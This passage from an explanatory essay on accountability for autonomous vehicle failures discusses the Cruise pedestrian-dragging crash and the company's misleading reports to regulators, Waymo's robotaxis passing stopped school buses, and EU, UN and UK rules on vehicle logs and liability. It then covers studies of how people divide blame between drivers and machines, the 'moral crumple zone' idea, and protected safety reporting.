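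The fallback was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not confirm this before the car moved. The laser sensors had a poor view so close to the vehicle. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Koopman argues that after losing track of a person it had probably just hit, the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

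A rule that keeps the car stationary after a possible collision with a person would be simple to enforce, but false alarms would leave cars blocking the road. Cruise's vehicles had already caused friction with San Francisco by obstructing traffic and emergency crews. A stationary car can also be dangerous on a fast road, but this car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where waiting for a person to check the cameras would have been a minor drawback.

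Earlier enforcement might have prevented the robotaxi's impact too. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane would have avoided contact. Before that, while she was crossing in front of it, the robotaxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. The software also did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. Rules that check a car against each neighbour separately can miss this danger.

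Police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. Cruise's investigators said the accident would not have happened without that driver. This is true of the first injury and, in the simple but-for sense of causation, of everything that followed. But the robotaxi had come to a complete stop before it dragged the pedestrian. A counterfactual query about that moment would hold the Nissan's conduct fixed and test whether the robotaxi would have stayed still if its software had registered a person underneath.

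### What Cruise told regulators

The records of this crash were good, but accountability failed because of what Cruise did with them. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Senior leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew before Cruise met regulators and city officials that day.

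Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The company was preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed its car for the whole accident. It showed journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

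At the time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, required a written report within a day of such a crash and an update on the tenth day. Both had to describe what happened after the collision. In its *Consent Order* with Cruise, NHTSA states that Cruise left the dragging out of both reports too, and first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. Yet Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging, before it filed the first report.

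California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, settled with the state's utilities commission for $112,500. Federal prosecutors added a $500,000 criminal fine, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated and set up a compliance programme.

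The accounts of Cruise's motives conflict. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. A company may agree to this partly to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what each employee intended. Quinn Emanuel's finding is also limited because the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) observes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

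Tamper-proof logs would not have solved this problem, because the video was authentic and Cruise's staff had seen it. The regulator needed either a truthful summary or enough time and technical access to examine the recording for itself.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and every US state requires vehicles to stop for that signal. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which cites a media report of the incident.

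Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its cars had one rule to remain stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading, and another not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car could stop correctly, calculate that it was obstructing the bus, and then drive past to get out of the way. The second rule already existed, but the problem appeared only after a software update on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

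A satisfiability solver could have found this conflict before release, as with the care robot's rules about privacy and room temperature. Waymo's engineers would then have had to decide which rule gives way. Road tests of the old software might have missed the conflict, because the software's predictions rarely triggered the second rule at a stopped bus. Checking the rules directly would not have depended on how often that happened.

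By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped took priority. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes by 1 December, at least one of them after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses, and said the company refused. Asked about the investigation, Waymo cited a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure concerns injuries overall and doesn't show whether the cars obey the law on passing stopped school buses.

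On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The order of the rules was irrelevant in this case because the car acted on a person's wrong answer. A stricter enforcement component could have kept the car stopped while its own sensors still detected a stop arm, whatever the assistant said.

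In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not yet identified the causes of the later incidents. They could include wrong answers from remote staff, faulty perception, or conflicts that the update did not remove.

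Outside evidence mattered throughout this case. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo's logs.

### The records and oversight that the law requires

As of December 2026, European law provides for many of the records that investigators need, but several of the main duties have not taken effect.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December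 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring program without these logs.

The Omnibus also affects fairness shields, which need each applicant's protected attribute. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the Omnibus permits processing sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in all AI systems, where previously this permission covered only high-risk ones. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. It is less clear that the permission covers a shield that uses ethnicity to decide individual cases, and discrimination law would still apply to those decisions.

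Cars mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk duties, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. The European Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

United Nations regulations, which many countries apply to new vehicles, require two kinds of recorder. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. Regulation 160 requires an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Together, the recorders can show who or what was in control and how the car moved. They would not have shown that Uber's software classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and they don't provide the program code needed to answer counterfactual queries.

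Injured people in the EU will gain better access to such evidence under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A company with poor logs could still argue that it has nothing to disclose. The Directive partly addresses this problem by letting courts presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

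Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses responsibility more directly. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will not be criminally liable for how it drives. Instead, an authorised company will answer to the regulator for the car's driving. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving once the car has asked them to take over and given them enough time. The Act's safety standard is that authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

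### Whom people blame

Laws can assign responsibility in advance, but jurors and the public have their own views about who is to blame. Psychologists study these views by asking people to judge invented crashes.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver intervened wrongly, killing a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was about to hit someone and the second driver failed to intervene. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise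 would have.

The Tempe crash fits the second kind of story because the software failed to brake and its human supervisor failed to intervene. Awad and colleagues warn that if juries set the standards for shared control, the public may react too weakly to faults in the machine. They suggest that legislation may be needed instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Niek Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation made the driver less able to avoid a crash. This pattern therefore can't be explained entirely by people overestimating what a supervisor can do. Participants may have thought that a driver who chose to rely on the automation had accepted the risk, or that the duty to supervise applied however hard it was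 to fulfil.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how courts will decide. Participants read a short description and face no consequences for a hasty answer, while jurors hear experts and lawyers from both sides. The experiments also measure how people divide blame between drivers and machines, but a court can fine a manufacturer without blaming the software itself. They still give good reason not to use public opinion to test whether responsibility has been assigned correctly.

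### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Accounts of the crash often emphasized the pilots' errors more than the design of the system that had left them in that position.

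The concept depends on how much control the person had, which differs among the three robot car cases:

| Person | What they could have done | How well the concept fits |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's operator | Braked in time, if she had been watching the road | Partly |
| Cruise's remote staff | Nothing before the car started dragging the pedestrian | Would fit if they took the blame |
| Waymo's remote assistant | Kept the car stopped by answering correctly | Depends on what the assistant could see |

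Defenders of the Tempe prosecution can fairly point out that the operator was streaming a television show when her job was to watch the road. The prosecution can still be criticized for how responsibility was shared. Uber chose to use a single operator, omit an alert, leave the emergency brake inactive and not check for distraction. An operator who relied entirely on the warning would have had only a fifth of a second to react. Her conviction corrected none of these choices, though Uber addressed several of them after the crash.

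Employing a human supervisor can therefore increase accountability on paper without making anyone safer. A named person answers for each failure, and the company may have less reason to build a reliable enforcement mechanism. A more defensible test would measure, before the system is used, how often supervisors prevent harm when it fails without warning. If they rarely succeed, the company should not be able to rely on them as a safeguard or pass responsibility to them. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring supervisors to have competence and authority, but even a trained supervisor with full authority can't act in a fifth of a second.

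### Whether fear of liability hides evidence

Blame can also reduce safety by discouraging people from reporting mistakes. An engineer who expects a lawsuit may describe a near miss vaguely, or not at all, so other companies can't learn from it.

Aviation is the main model for protected reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. Federal law also prevents people from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a civil claim for damages, although they can use the underlying facts.

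The case for extending this to autonomous systems is that near misses are far more common than crashes and reveal the same faults. Waymo's cars, for example, passed many school buses without hitting a child. If companies freely shared reports of such events, a competitor whose system had a similar conflict between rules could fix it before anyone was hurt.

Opponents reply that companies could use the protection to hide evidence from victims and regulators. Cruise is a difficult case for supporters of protection because its leaders were worried mainly about headlines, and legal immunity would not have removed that fear. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Quinn Emanuel also blamed an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, which confidentiality might have reinforced.

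A simple calculation shows how protection and penalties could work together. Suppose a truthful report would cost a company $10 million in claims and lost business. If the company leaves out the damaging fact, investigators will discover it with probability q, and the company will then pay the $10 million plus a penalty F. Honesty costs less on average only if

q × (10 + F) > 10.

F must exceed $2.5 million if q is 0.8, and $10 million if q is 0.5. Cruise's three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, though losing its permit probably cost it far more. Protected reporting reduces what a company loses by being honest, while independent evidence, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's buses, raises the chance of discovery. Either change reduces the penalty needed to make honesty worthwhile.

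This suggests protecting a person's voluntary account of a mistake while keeping the car's logs and videos available to regulators and injured people. Employees could then explain what went wrong without giving claimants a confession, and the company could not use their reports to hide the recorded facts. This would not suit every case, because an engineer's explanation may be the only evidence that managers knew about a defect. Protection would therefore have to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and people would then worry about what investigators would count as deliberate.

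Britain's Act separates the two functions in a similar way. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if what they concealed leads to a death or serious injury.
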